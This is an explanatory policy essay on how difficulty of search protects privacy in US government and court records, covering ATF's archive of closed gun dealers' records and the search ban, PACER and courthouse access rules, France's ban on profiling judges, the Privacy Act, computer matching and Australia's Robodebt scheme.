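These laws leave some registries in place. ATF keeps one for machine guns, silencers and a few other weapons under a 1934 law, and several states have their own. The 1986 act bans a registry, but it also wrote into statute an older rule that dealers who close for good must hand their records to the government, so ATF has to collect records from which someone could build one. The Senate had passed a version that would have stopped the government from keeping those records in one place or entering them into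 a computer, but the final act left that out.

### From a serial number to a buyer

A trace starts when police recover a gun and send its maker and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center in Martinsburg, West Virginia. Software checks the gun against the few databases ATF is allowed to keep, such as the one of reports dealers must file when somebody buys two or more handguns within five business days. If there is no match, an analyst asks the manufacturer which distributor received the gun. The distributor names the next business in the chain, and the analyst continues to the shop that sold the gun to a member of the public. The shop finds the form from that sale and gives the analyst the buyer's name. Each business has 24 hours to answer.

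The trace normally ends there, because dealers' records do not cover later sales between private owners. The name is only a lead, since the buyer may have sold the gun years ago or had it stolen. ATF says in an October fact sheet that it handles more than 600,000 trace requests a year and that about 75% produce a lead police can use (ATF, 2026).

If the shop has closed, the analyst has to find the form among the images. ATF files the images by the dealer's licence number and by date, so the analyst narrows the dealer's records to the likely months and then reads page by page until the serial number turns up, which sometimes takes thousands of pages. *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026) describes the records as searchable by serial number, but in 2016 ATF had indexed only about 1% of them that way.

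In 2023, analysts used closed dealers' records in 46% of all traces, according to *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026), a submission by the gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety. They also used these records to trace the rifle that a gunman fired at Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024.

ATF can trace a gun to a person, but it can't readily look up a person's guns, much as a printed phone book makes it easy to find a number from a name but very hard to find a name from a number. Because every search has to begin with a particular gun, the rule limits how many searches ATF can do, and whom it looks up depends mostly on events rather than on its own choice.

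For decades, ATF's records from closed dealers were hard to search because they were on microfilm, and finding a name meant reading through it (one of Surden's latent constraints). In 2006 ATF began scanning the records into a computer system, but it chose not to use optical character recognition, the already common software that turns scanned pages into searchable text. It also converts electronic files from dealers into plain images. Steve Dettelbach, a former ATF director, told members of Congress that the agency pays extra to have the search function removed from Adobe Acrobat, a program for reading documents.

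### What the auditors found

Members of Congress asked GAO to check whether ATF was obeying the spending ban. The auditors found 25 firearms-related data systems, 16 of which contained information about buyers, and examined four that analysts use to trace guns.

| System | What it held | Did it comply with the spending ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-Business Records Imaging System | 297 million images from closed businesses | Yes |
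| Access 2000 | Sales data of manufacturers, importers and wholesalers, searchable by serial number | Yes for active companies, no for closed ones |
| Firearm Recovery Notification Program | Guns that ATF suspected of links to crime | Yes, except for a regional programme from 2007 to 2009 |
| Multiple Sales | Reports of people who bought several guns within a few days | Yes, but ATF broke its own rule on deleting names |

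GAO read the ban on "centralizing" records in light of its purpose and concluded that the image archive complied, though a literal reading might rule out an archive of 297 million images. Another law requires dealers who close to hand over their records, and GAO reasoned that ATF may keep those records together as long as it does no more with them than tracing requires. GAO gave weight to the fact that nobody could search the buyers' details as text.

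Access 2000 failed for the same reason. Companies that join keep their sales data on servers at their own sites, and analysts look up one serial number at a time, so the company doesn't have to answer a hundred calls a day. Starting in 2000, when eight of these companies closed, ATF moved their data to a single server of its own. Analysts still searched only by exact serial number, but officials told GAO that they could have reconfigured the server to search any field, including buyers' details. No law authorised ATF to keep closed companies' data that way. ATF agreed that this was a violation and deleted the data in March 2016.

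The regional programme dealt with gun smuggling to Mexico. During routine inspections near the border, ATF staff wrote down the serial numbers of certain used guns, mostly in pawnshops, and entered them into a database meant for guns linked to criminal investigations. They were not supposed to record who bought the guns. ATF's lawyers reviewed the programme, and the agency cancelled it in October 2009 but did not delete the data until March 2016, during GAO's audit. The reports of multiple sales had a similar problem on a smaller scale. ATF's policy was to delete a buyer's name after two years if nobody had traced the gun, but it kept more than 10,000 names past that deadline, until May 2016.

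GAO found no sign that ATF had built a list of gun owners. The violations came from staff who wanted faster traces. ATF complied each time auditors objected, which is some evidence that the ban works. But the Access 2000 server ran for about fifteen years before auditors objected to it, which suggests that the ban also depends on somebody checking.

### What it would cost to read the images

Without text recognition, an agency would have to look at every image to find everything one person had bought. No agency would do this for one gun owner, because at ten seconds each, 1.3 billion images would take about 3.6 million hours, or a year's work for 1,800 people.

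A machine could read all the records once, after which every search would cost almost nothing. If reading cost $1,000 per million pages, the archive's 1.3 billion pages would cost $1.3 million. ATF was receiving about 6.8 million additional records a month in fiscal 2025, which would add roughly $6,800 a month.

This is a hypothetical calculation, and nobody has announced a plan to read the records this way. The price per page is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If faded forms and bad handwriting made the work ten times as expensive, it would cost $13 million, which a national government could easily afford. The total would reach $1 billion only if each page cost 77 cents to read.

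The result would be a poor registry. It would contain misread names, old addresses and people who had since sold their guns, and it would omit everyone who had bought only from shops that are still open. But a government that wanted a list of likely gun owners might accept the gaps, and the errors would mostly hurt people listed by mistake.

The missing text layer still stops a single employee from looking up a neighbour or an ex-husband by name. To get around it, the employee would have to copy the images, pay for the processing and involve colleagues, any of whom might report it. If the agency itself or a president decided to make the records searchable, the missing layer would delay them by a few weeks at most, and the protection against such a decision comes from the law.

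The law also seems to forbid more than name searches. GAO found that the Access 2000 server violated the spending ban, even though it worked much like software that reads only serial numbers and retrieves nothing by name. By that reasoning, ATF would probably need permission from Congress to use such software, even though it would be harmless and would spare analysts a great deal of reading.

### Whether the registry already exists

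Gun-rights groups say that ATF already has a registry and has merely switched off the search. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee (Pratt, 2026), Gun Owners of America asked Congress to eliminate what it called a registry of gun owners, and argued that registration leads to confiscation. Representative Michael Cloud (2026) and other members of Congress wrote to ATF in February that its "illegal, digital, searchable gun registry" probably held more than a billion records, and complained that they had waited almost a year for the exact number. Tuccille (2026), in *The ATF Created a Backdoor Gun Registry. Lawmakers Want an Explanation*, blames policy changes under President Biden for helping ATF get around the ban. One of these was a 2022 rule that made dealers keep their records for as long as they stay in business. Previously, dealers could destroy most records after 20 years.

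The archive is growing. In May 2026, ATF reported that it held 1.3 billion images as of June 2025. By October, Vespa (2026), in *GOP Congressman Wants to Know Why the ATF Essentially Has a Gun Database*, put the total at 1.4 billion records, about what one would expect from ATF's monthly intake.

Robert Cekada, now ATF's director, told the Senate in February 2026 that the records are "not organized as a comprehensive registry of firearms or firearm owners". Everytown calls the fear of a registry unfounded. It says ATF has not built one and would not, because the law prohibits it.

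The two sides disagree more about what "registry" means than about the facts. ATF doesn't have a registry if the word means a collection that an official can search for a person's guns. If the word also covers a collection that the government could make searchable in this way within weeks, the archive comes close, at least for sales by closed dealers. Justice Kagan took something like this broader view of Google's database in *Chatrie*.

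Cloud's word "searchable" is misleading because it suggests that an official can find an owner by typing a name. But Everytown's answer relies on a spending ban, which Congress can repeal by the same ordinary vote that created it, so it does little to reassure people who worry about what a future Congress or president might do.

### Destroying the records instead

ATF has now proposed to remove part of the archive. Its *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a draft rule published on 6 May, would let dealers destroy most records after either 20 or 30 years. It would also require ATF to destroy closed dealers' records once it had held them for the same period. ATF would permanently keep manufacturers' and importers' acquisition records, because these rarely identify a private owner. ATF estimates that 500 million of its images are more than 20 years old. It says that deleting old records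 would save work and "alleviate concerns" that it has built or will build a registry.

In May, three House Democrats, Lee, Frost and Mfume (2026), complained that the changes appeared to follow the wishes of Gun Owners of America. The public could comment until 4 August, and the rule was still a proposal on 22 September, when Parsons wrote about it for Everytown's news site. A House subcommittee held a hearing on ATF on 18 November, and the committee said in a press release carried by Targeted News Service that the agency must ensure its record keeping does not violate gun owners' rights.

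ATF's own figures give a rough price for the extra protection. In fiscal 2024, it traced 464,325 guns to a buyer, and 49,920 of those traces, or 11%, used records more than 20 years old. With a limit of 30 years, the number at risk falls to 29,377, or 6%. The total for fiscal 2025 was about the same, at 50,972 traces using records over 20 years old. (One table in the proposal gives 24,885 for that year, but this matches the figure for the first half of fiscal 2026.)

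The losses would probably start lower than 49,920 a year. Nearly all the traces that used old records seem to have relied on closed dealers' files, and ATF's time limit for keeping those files runs from the day it receives them. ATF could therefore keep the record of a 1995 sale until 2035 if the dealer closed in 2015. Everytown estimates a higher loss of more than 67,000 guns a year, but it applies the share of old guns among successful traces to all traces, including the quarter or so that don't lead to a buyer.

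Nobody knows how many crimes would go unsolved, because ATF has told Congress that it can't link its traces to convictions. Between 2010 and 2021, when dealers could throw away old records, 16,324 traces failed because they had done so, and 1,013 of those concerned a homicide or attempted homicide. If the same share held for 49,920 failed traces a year, about 3,100 of them would concern a homicide or attempted homicide. But 500 million old images yield about 50,000 leads a year, or one for every 10,000 images, and most of the people in them will never interest the police.

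ATF did not estimate how much money the rule would save dealers or the agency, so the case for it depends heavily on privacy. Destroying the records protects privacy much better than banning searches, because a future government could lift a ban, and thieves could ignore it, copy the images and read them by machine. Destruction is also permanent, so if Congress later decided that old guns mattered more than it had thought, it could change the rule but not recover the records.

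A search ban lets police keep nearly all the benefit of the records, but people have to trust that officials will keep obeying it. Congress gave up that benefit for background checks and chose to have the records destroyed. Those records would have made a far better registry than old paper forms, because they reach the government electronically with the buyer's name attached. Even then, someone has to check that the data is destroyed, since the border programme's data still existed more than six years after the programme ended.

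ATF may also lack the authority to delete these images so soon. According to Everytown, a schedule that the National Archives approved in 2005 lets ATF destroy them only when they are 50 years old or when it no longer needs them, whichever is later. ATF would need the Archives to approve a new schedule. A compromise would be to adopt the 30-year limit and keep the search ban, which would preserve about 20,000 of the traces that a 20-year limit would put at risk each year.

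### Student records and patient numbers

Congress has used similar bans for students and patients, but in those cases it stopped the government from creating a tool for linking records. The Higher Education Opportunity Act of 2008 denied the government authority to build a federal database that follows individual students through college, except for systems needed to run existing programmes such as student aid. Colleges keep the detailed records and mostly send the government totals. This protects students from having a single federal file on their education, but it also makes it harder to find out whether someone who left one college graduated from another. The ban did not stop a private organisation, the National Student Clearinghouse, from collecting enrolment records from most colleges, and the Clearinghouse can now often answer that question.

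In 1996 Congress passed a health insurance law, known as HIPAA, that required the health department to adopt a standard identifier for every patient. Critics feared that a single number would make it easy to gather a person's whole medical history, and starting with the fiscal 1999 budget, Congress repeatedly barred the department from spending money on adopting one without further approval. Hospitals that exchange records have had to match them by name, date of birth and address. They sometimes miss a patient's file or mix up two people, which can be dangerous if the file lists an allergy.

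The ban on patient numbers gives less protection as matching improves, because it only withholds one convenient way of joining files. The agents that Ko and colleagues tested needed only a few film ratings and no common identifier, and a medical file contains far more clues. Preventing files from being joined would require a rule against linking the databases. The gun law is better suited to such agents because it forbids officials to retrieve a record by name, however easy that becomes.

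## Court and criminal records that are public but hard to search

The public cannot see ATF's gun records, but anyone may walk into an American courthouse and read most of its files. This openness used to expose people less than it might have, because a stranger who wanted someone's whole criminal history had to work out which courthouses held parts of it and visit each one. Such records have "practical obscurity", meaning that they are open to anyone but hard to find or combine. The Supreme Court recognised this as a form of privacy in 1989, in a case about one man's criminal record, and courts later used the idea when deciding what to put online.

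### The rap sheet of Charles Medico

In 1978 Robert Schakne, a CBS reporter, asked the FBI for the criminal records of four brothers named Medico, with help from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The brothers ran a Pennsylvania company that had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman, and state investigators linked them to organised crime. Schakne made the request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers law enforcement records whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy.

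Since the 1920s, the FBI has compiled rap sheets, which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and sentences. It released the sheets of three of the Medico brothers after they died, but refused to release Charles Medico's. The requesters sued, arguing that the FBI could not invade his privacy by repeating what public court files already showed.

An appeals court at first ruled against the FBI because it believed that states generally released criminal-history summaries. The government's lawyers then pointed out that most states refused to, as Schulz (2016) recounts in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. All nine Supreme Court justices later sided with the FBI.

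Justice John Paul Stevens first asked whether Medico still had any privacy to protect. He reasoned that people who disclose something in one setting do not give up control of it everywhere, and that how much privacy remains depends on how widely the facts have spread and how long ago. Medico's arrests and convictions were scattered across courthouses and decades. A stranger would learn far more from a single sheet that gathered them than from any one file. This is similar to the reasoning behind the mosaic theory. Stevens added that if the facts were "freely available", nobody would need FOIA to get them.

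He then held that, under FOIA, only the public interest in what the government is doing could justify the invasion. Medico's convictions would show nothing about how the congressman or the defence department had behaved. It also made no difference that a reporter wanted the sheet for a news story. *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the U.S. Department of Justice's guidance to agencies, put the principle as "disclosure to one is disclosure to all".

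Finally, Stevens held that privacy would outweigh the public interest in disclosure for every private citizen's rap sheet, so the FBI could refuse all requests for them without weighing each one. Two justices did not join him on this point.

The argument about free availability is the weakest part, because it applies to anything that anyone requests. *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), an article in The News Media & The Law from the press group that lost the case, describes how the appeals court in Washington later applied the argument to a man who requested documents he had already obtained under FOIA some years before. The court turned him down, presuming that the documents were no longer freely available because he was using FOIA to ask for them.

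The article also disputes the claim that rap sheets reveal nothing about government. For example, arrests that never lead to a prosecution can show which cases prosecutors choose to drop. Because officials are not allowed to consider why someone wants a record, they have to give a reporter investigating corruption the same answer as a nosy neighbour.

The ruling lets the FBI keep its own compilation private, but it does not stop anyone from gathering the records from courthouses and making another. Medico's privacy therefore still depended on how much work that took.

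### What courts keep off the internet

The federal courts opened an online records system called PACER in 1988. At first it offered only case summaries and docket sheets (lists of what has happened in each case) over a dial-up line. As courts began to put whole files online, they had to decide whether to keep them somewhat hard to find, as paper files had been.

Rule 5.2(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits online access to case files in claims for Social Security benefits and in immigration cases, such as challenges to deportation or detention. The parties and their lawyers can read the whole file from anywhere. Everyone else can read the docket and the judge's orders and opinions online, but has to go to the courthouse for the rest, unless the judge decides otherwise. These files tend to be full of medical histories, family details and accounts of persecution.

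California's courts apply a broader rule. In eleven kinds of case, including criminal, family, juvenile and mental health cases, the public can view electronic files only at the courthouse. Judges can make an exception for a criminal case that attracts an extraordinary number of requests, but they must give five days' notice and should have addresses, dates of birth and similar details blacked out where feasible.

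Most other civil files are available online, but users have to look up each case by number, title or party name, and courts are not allowed to release files in bulk. The committee behind the rule said that reading one file is different in kind from collecting thousands and extracting personal details, which companies might do for reasons unrelated to the courts.

### What an AI agent would have to pay

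PACER charges 10 cents a page. According to a notice from the U.S. Courts, *PACER Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027* (2026), this will rise to 12 cents in January, but anyone who runs up $40 or less in a quarter will pay nothing. That allows about 333 free pages a quarter, often enough to look into one person's lawsuits, while a million pages would cost $120,000.

AI doesn't reduce the fee, because an AI agent pays the same amount as a person. But reading used to cost much more than the fee. If a person takes two minutes a page and earns $25 an hour, reading a million pages costs about $833,000. At the price assumed earlier for the gun records, a machine could read them for $1,000. With the $120,000 fee included, the total falls from about $953,000 to $121,000.

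The fee also stops protecting a document once someone has paid it and shared a copy. The courts did not design the fee to protect privacy. Law360 reports in *PACER Fees Will Rise To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades* that they are raising it to help pay for an upgrade that could cost $800 million, which they say they need because of cyberattacks.

California's case-by-case lookup does even less to slow an agent down. It relies on users getting tired of typing in names, but the same rule lets courts distribute their case indexes in bulk, and an agent can work through an entire index. Suppose a court has 100,000 civil files online. A clerk spending three minutes on each would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to open them all. Ten agents, each taking 30 seconds per file, would finish in about three and a half days. A clumsy search page also does little to slow an agent, which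 can use the page as a person would, without tiring.

A rule that someone must come to the courthouse is different, because an AI agent cannot go and has to hire a person who will. Such people are easy to find. BRB Publications' *The National Directory of Local Onsite Record Retrievers and Record Vendors* lists more than 2,200 of them by county. But they still need paying for their time. If a retriever charged $30 a file, 10 files would cost $300 and 100,000 would cost $3 million, and a better AI model would not lower either figure. The buyer would also have to decide which files are worth $30. Requiring physical presence therefore still limits how many files people request and makes them choose which ones, but it does little to let anyone refuse a request, since court staff have to show a public file to whoever asks.

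Requiring people to visit the courthouse deters distant strangers more than people nearby. A man who wants to read his ex-wife's custody file, for example, may live ten minutes away. Only one person has to make the trip, because copies can be resold. A company that pays $30 for a file and sells it to a hundred customers has spent 30 cents per sale. LexisNexis's *Public Records*, an undated piece of marketing material, advertises 637.3 million criminal records. Under California's rule, if a judge later closes a file, the court need not do anything about copies the public has already made.

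### Automated collection and how courts have responded

Automated collection of court records is already routine. Free Law Project, a non-profit that campaigns for open court records, told supporters in its October newsletter that it runs scrapers, programs that copy data from websites, on courts across the country (*FLP Insider*, 2026). It puts the results in public archives. There is much less evidence that people are using AI agents to collect court records.

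In November 2026, several California courts went without online services after a vendor, Journal Technologies, detected suspicious automated activity, EconoTimes reported in *Alameda and Marin Courts Suspend Online Portals After Suspicious Activity* (2026). Alameda County told people with urgent filings to bring them in person, and Marin County went back to paper for criminal and juvenile cases. In Los Angeles, users could not reserve civil hearings, according to *LA Court Online Services Remain Offline After Security Incident* (2026). Ventura County's case search was still down on 23 November, Orozco (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity concerns continue to impact Ventura County Superior Court's online system*.

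The activity may have been an attack on the vendor's systems rather than an attempt to copy files, so it would be wrong to count it as mass scraping, let alone by AI. But it suggests that if courts cannot tell harmful automated traffic from the ordinary kind, they will go back to paper and in-person visits, and people with ordinary business will have to wait.

### The objection from open justice

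People can judge how well courts use public power only if they can see what happens in them. Mullin (2026), in *Court Records Should Be Free*, argues that the records belong to the public and that PACER's fees keep people from them. Reitman (2026), in *PACER Fees Are Going Up 20%. They Should Be Going Away*, notes that the price per page began at 7 cents and has only gone up, and doubts that the latest increase will end after five years as promised.

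Remote-access limits cause more trouble than fees for anyone who follows many cases. A Fordham Law Review note, *Remote Access Restrictions to Immigration-Related Court Records* (2026), lists a reporter's choices under Rule 5.2(c): travel to the courthouse, pay somebody else to go, or ask the judge to lift the restriction. None of these is practical for a small newsroom that wants to compare detention cases in twenty cities. The rule also hampers a detained immigrant whose lawyer wants to see which evidence persuaded a judge in another state, because the lawyer can read the decision online but not the documents filed in the case.

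Local practice can make this worse. In a February letter, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) complained that the federal court in western Pennsylvania apparently would not let visitors copy files in habeas cases, in which prisoners and detainees ask a judge to review whether the government may hold them. A reporter would have to travel to the courthouse and take notes by hand.

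A company that sells background checks can afford people to retrieve records in every county. Making records hard to search therefore least hinders the businesses that profit from them, and people with a record may still lose jobs and flats because of it.

Bill Girdner, the editor of Courthouse News Service, calls practical obscurity an ideology and part of a reaction against the openness that computers brought (*Relativity*, 2025). His publication adds that paper files were never obscure, because every court kept a public index. Those indexes worked for anyone who already knew which courthouse to visit, but the country has thousands of courthouses, and none of their indexes would have told Schakne where else to look for Charles Medico.

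### The case for keeping some files at the courthouse

Defenders of the limits reply that the public has lost no access. California's committee points out that the public can still see at least as much as it could on paper, and much more in most civil cases. In 2004, Utah's Judicial Council conceded that practical obscurity might prove to be "a quaint, Luddite notion", but thought it helped balance access and privacy for the time being. The council still recommended putting records online.

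They also point to what the files contain. In *Privacy and Court Records*, Ardia mentions Social Security numbers and the names of sexual assault victims, and says that people long regarded the harm from publishing this information as insignificant because the files were so hard to search. Many of the people in them, such as witnesses, children and former spouses, did not choose to go to court. Ardia would make litigants, rather than court staff, responsible for protecting this information. Removing a name before filing hides it from every reader, human or machine, but the agents that Wen and Li tested could often identify people without a name.

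The defence is convincing for divorce and custody files, which reveal a lot about families and usually little about the government. It is weaker for immigration cases, because the government is a party to every one and the files show how it decides whom to detain and deport. Stevens said that this kind of public interest should count. One federal court has reached a similar view. After a request from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it concluded that its existing rules both impeded the public and gave too little protection to the people in the files, and it proposed new ones. A rule can easily fail in both ways if it keeps reporters away but lets any visitor read an asylum seeker's full story.

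### France's ban on profiling judges

France has tried leaving the records open and forbidding one use of them. When its parliament was planning to publish court decisions online, some judges feared that companies would use the data to rank them. Two members of parliament, Forteza and Belhamiti (2018), observed in *Amendement no CL721* that no European country removed judges' names from decisions, and proposed banning the reuse of the names instead. Their amendment lapsed, but the governing party took up a more detailed version, *Amendement no 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018), which the National Assembly adopted. The ban became law in March 2019.

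It forbids anyone to reuse the identity of judges or court clerks if the purpose or effect is to "evaluate, analyse, compare or predict" how they do their work. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Terlier and colleagues wanted to prevent claims that one judge is harsher than another, or sides more often with women than with men.

The developer who writes as pommedeterresautee gave evidence to a government study of the question, and recalls in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that judges themselves disagreed about where to draw the line. The study warned that scores for individual judges would let people target them, run campaigns against them or shop around for a lenient court. It also warned that the public could lose trust in the law if outcomes seemed to depend on who was deciding. Rankings could also be statistically misleading. French judges often sit in panels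 and do not publish dissents, so a judge's score could include decisions she had voted against.

Legal scholars objected that France had made it a crime to study how its judges decide. If outcomes depend on the judge, the public has good reason to want to know, and hiding the pattern doesn't help a defendant who is assigned a harsh judge. The ban also differs from the American rules because it shields officials from scrutiny of how they use their power, whereas Stevens shielded a private citizen because the citizen's record showed nothing about the government.

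AI makes the ban harder to enforce evenly. A lawyer can now ask a model to read a judge's published decisions and suggest which arguments she is likely to accept. This is probably illegal in France, but nobody outside the lawyer's office would know. An academic who tests whether judges treat men and women differently has to publish the results, and so is much easier to prosecute.

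## Government databases kept apart

The FBI could withhold Charles Medico's rap sheet because the sheet gathered facts that were otherwise scattered. Congress had already acted on a similar worry about the government's own files. Federal agencies hold tax returns, earnings records, benefit claims and immigration files on most people in the United States, but each agency mainly keeps its own. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits when agencies may share records about a person, and a 1988 law makes them check the result of a computer match before they cut anyone's benefits.

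Since March 2025, the US federal government has been removing barriers between its databases. One new link lets states check millions of voters against Social Security records. In September 2026, the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the link while a lawsuit continues.

### The plan for a national data centre

In 1965, a committee of social scientists proposed that the government combine its statistics in a National Data Center. Time magazine reported that the centre would take data from some 20 bureaus, including the Social Security Administration, the Census Bureau and the tax authorities.

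The centre's supporters wanted better research and had no interest in individuals. But to find out whether job training raises earnings, for example, a researcher has to match each person's training records at one agency with their earnings records at another. The centre would therefore have needed an identifier for each person, probably the Social Security number, and an official could have used it to look somebody up.

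The planners knew that people had given much of the data in confidence, and they meant to disguise it, according to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics. Many members of Congress were not reassured. Representative Cornelius Gallagher said his concern was "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". The plan failed after hearings in 1966 and 1967. The historian Sarah Igo, cited by the History News Network, thinks the centre mostly gave people a focus for unease they already felt about computers. Kraus, a historian at the Census Bureau, notes that agencies came to share and link more data anyway as technology and statistical methods improved (Kraus, 2013).

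### The Privacy Act of 1974

Under the Privacy Act, a federal agency may not give a record about someone to anyone else, including another agency, without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. An agency that wants to use its records in a new way must publish a notice at least 30 days beforehand and invite comments. Agencies must also keep their records accurate enough to be fair to the people in them. The Act protects citizens and permanent residents, but not other immigrants.

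These rules slow each new use, because someone has to justify it in public and wait a month. They also give an official who receives an improper request a legal ground for refusing. Congressional documents from the time say the Act would make it "legally impossible" to assemble a "1984" dossier on a citizen. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted them in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a ruling on the new voter checks.

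That was too optimistic, because the Act has wide exceptions. The most important allows any "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. In 1977 the federal welfare department compared welfare rolls with the government's payroll to find employees who were claiming benefits improperly, and agencies came to defend such comparisons as routine. In 1987 the White House budget office issued guidance that stretched the term to cover uses officials considered "necessary and proper". An agency can also sometimes avoid having to claim a routine use by buying similar data from a broker.

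### The 1988 law on computer matching

An agency "matches" two lists when it uses a computer to find people who appear on both. Someone on both a welfare roll and a payroll may be cheating, but the match may also be due to two people sharing a name, a mistyped number, or a job that started after the benefits ended.

Congress dealt with such mistakes in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Before two agencies match records, they must sign a written agreement stating the match's purpose, their legal authority, the records they will use and the savings they expect. A board of senior officials at each federal agency involved must approve it. The agreement lasts at most 18 months, and the board can extend it by up to a year.

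The Act also protects people flagged by a match. Before an agency reduces or stops someone's benefits, it must verify the information independently. For income, it must confirm the amount, whether the person could use it, and when they had it. The agency must then tell the person what it found and give them time to contest it, usually 30 days. The agency's board can waive independent verification for some basic information if it is highly confident that the data are accurate.

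The verification rule deliberately requires human work in a process that a computer could finish alone. Suppose a match flags 100,000 people and a caseworker needs two hours to check each one. The checks would occupy 100 caseworkers for a year, so the agency has a reason to start with the most suspicious cases and leave weak ones alone.

The Act applies to matches about federal benefits, debts that people owe to benefit programmes, and the federal payroll. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* and the Department of Justice's text of the law list several matches that it leaves out, including:

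- matches for research or statistics, where agencies may not use the data against a particular person;
- matches to gather evidence against named people in a law enforcement investigation that has already begun;
- many matches of tax information, such as those that find a refund the government can seize for a debt.

Since 2010 the Act has also exempted the health department's searches for fraud, waste and abuse. It is unclear whether an official who removes a voter after a match must follow the verification rule, because voting is not a federal benefit.

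The 1988 Act also states that nothing in it authorises a national data bank or a direct link between agencies' computer systems. This is weaker than a ban, because another law could authorise either one.

### Robodebt

Australia's government removed the human check from a similar data match, in a scheme later known as Robodebt. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, pays benefits every fortnight and reduces them when recipients earn money. For years it had compared the earnings people reported with what their employers told the tax office. When the figures differed, staff chose which cases to pursue, contacted the person and, if necessary, obtained payroll records from the employer. The agency already used algorithms to find mismatches, as Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* points out, but in 2015 it began to rely on the match alone.

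Under the new scheme, Centrelink sent people a letter asking them to explain the mismatch. Some never received it, and others no longer had payslips from years before. When people did not supply better figures, the software spread their annual earnings evenly over every fortnight of the period.

Take a student who earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the Australian tax year, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The software concludes that Centrelink overpaid the student by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and demands A$5,850, although the student owes nothing. (The benefit rule here is simplified.)

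Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but not for casual and seasonal workers, who are also more likely to go on and off benefits. An agency following the American law of 1988 would have caught the mistake, because the law requires it to confirm when the person had the income.

Staff had been pursuing about 20,000 cases a year, but by late 2016 the automated system was starting about 20,000 a week. According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or about A$4,000 each. Recipients now had to do the checking themselves, often without the records or legal powers that staff had used.

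Other safeguards were too weak to stop the scheme. Officials in the social services department warned early in 2015 that it might need a change in the law, but the proposal that reached Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, according to the law journal LSJ. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the agency kept sending demands to other people.

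A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024), the commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the rules for calculating income. Witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

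By then the government had settled a class action. In 2020 it agreed to cancel the debts based on averaging, refund about A$750 million it had collected and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The scheme did address a real problem, since some people under-report their earnings and staff could not follow up every mismatch. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each payday, so Centrelink can see when someone earned the money instead of guessing. This data makes automating the comparison much less dangerous, though somebody still has to deal with employers' mistakes.

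### The order against "information silos"

In *Executive Order 14243* (2025), signed on 20 March, President Trump argued that removing "unnecessary barriers" to government data would reduce duplication and help detect overpayments and fraud. The order directs agency heads to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records and to let agencies share and consolidate them. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), it also directs them to obtain "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data held by outside companies.

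The case for the order is substantial. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. An agency may keep paying a pension to a dead person because another agency has the record of the death. Sharing records can also help honest people, who would no longer have to prove their income to three offices that could look it up.

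The watchdog group POGO argues that the order goes against good data security practice and serves deportation more than efficiency. Consolidated files give a thief or a curious employee more to find in one place. How much an official should see also depends on the purpose of the search. Checking whether a pensioner has died requires very little information, and fraud prevention does not by itself justify access to everything else in the file.

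An executive order cannot repeal the Privacy Act, so the government still needs legal authority for each new use.

### Checking voters' citizenship

The most contested new link is in SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a system run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Agencies have used it since the 1980s to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits, and some states later used it to check voters. A second executive order in March 2025 told DHS and the Social Security Administration to help states check the citizenship of everyone registered to vote. DHS launched the expanded system two months later.

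| | Old SAVE | Enlarged SAVE |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Mostly immigrants and naturalised citizens | Almost anyone with a Social Security number |
| Number needed | An immigration number | A Social Security number, or part of one |
| Records searched first | Immigration records | Social Security records |
| Searches | One person at a time | Whole lists |

Texas has more than 18 million registered voters. Looking them up one at a time, at three minutes a search, would take 900,000 hours, or a year's work for 450 people. The state would also have needed immigration numbers, which it mostly did not have. The enlarged system handled more than a million requests a day, according to Solicitor General Sauer's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026). At that rate, it could check all of Texas's voters in under three weeks. The one-at-a-time search was probably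 an outdated design, but Congress had deliberately restricted the sharing of Social Security records.

A state uploads a list of names, birth dates and identifying numbers, which SAVE compares with Social Security records. If the records show that a voter is a citizen, the search ends. If they don't, and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 other systems, and an analyst reviews any case that is still unresolved. Without an immigration number, the case can go back to the state without an analyst's review. The state then has to supply more information or ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

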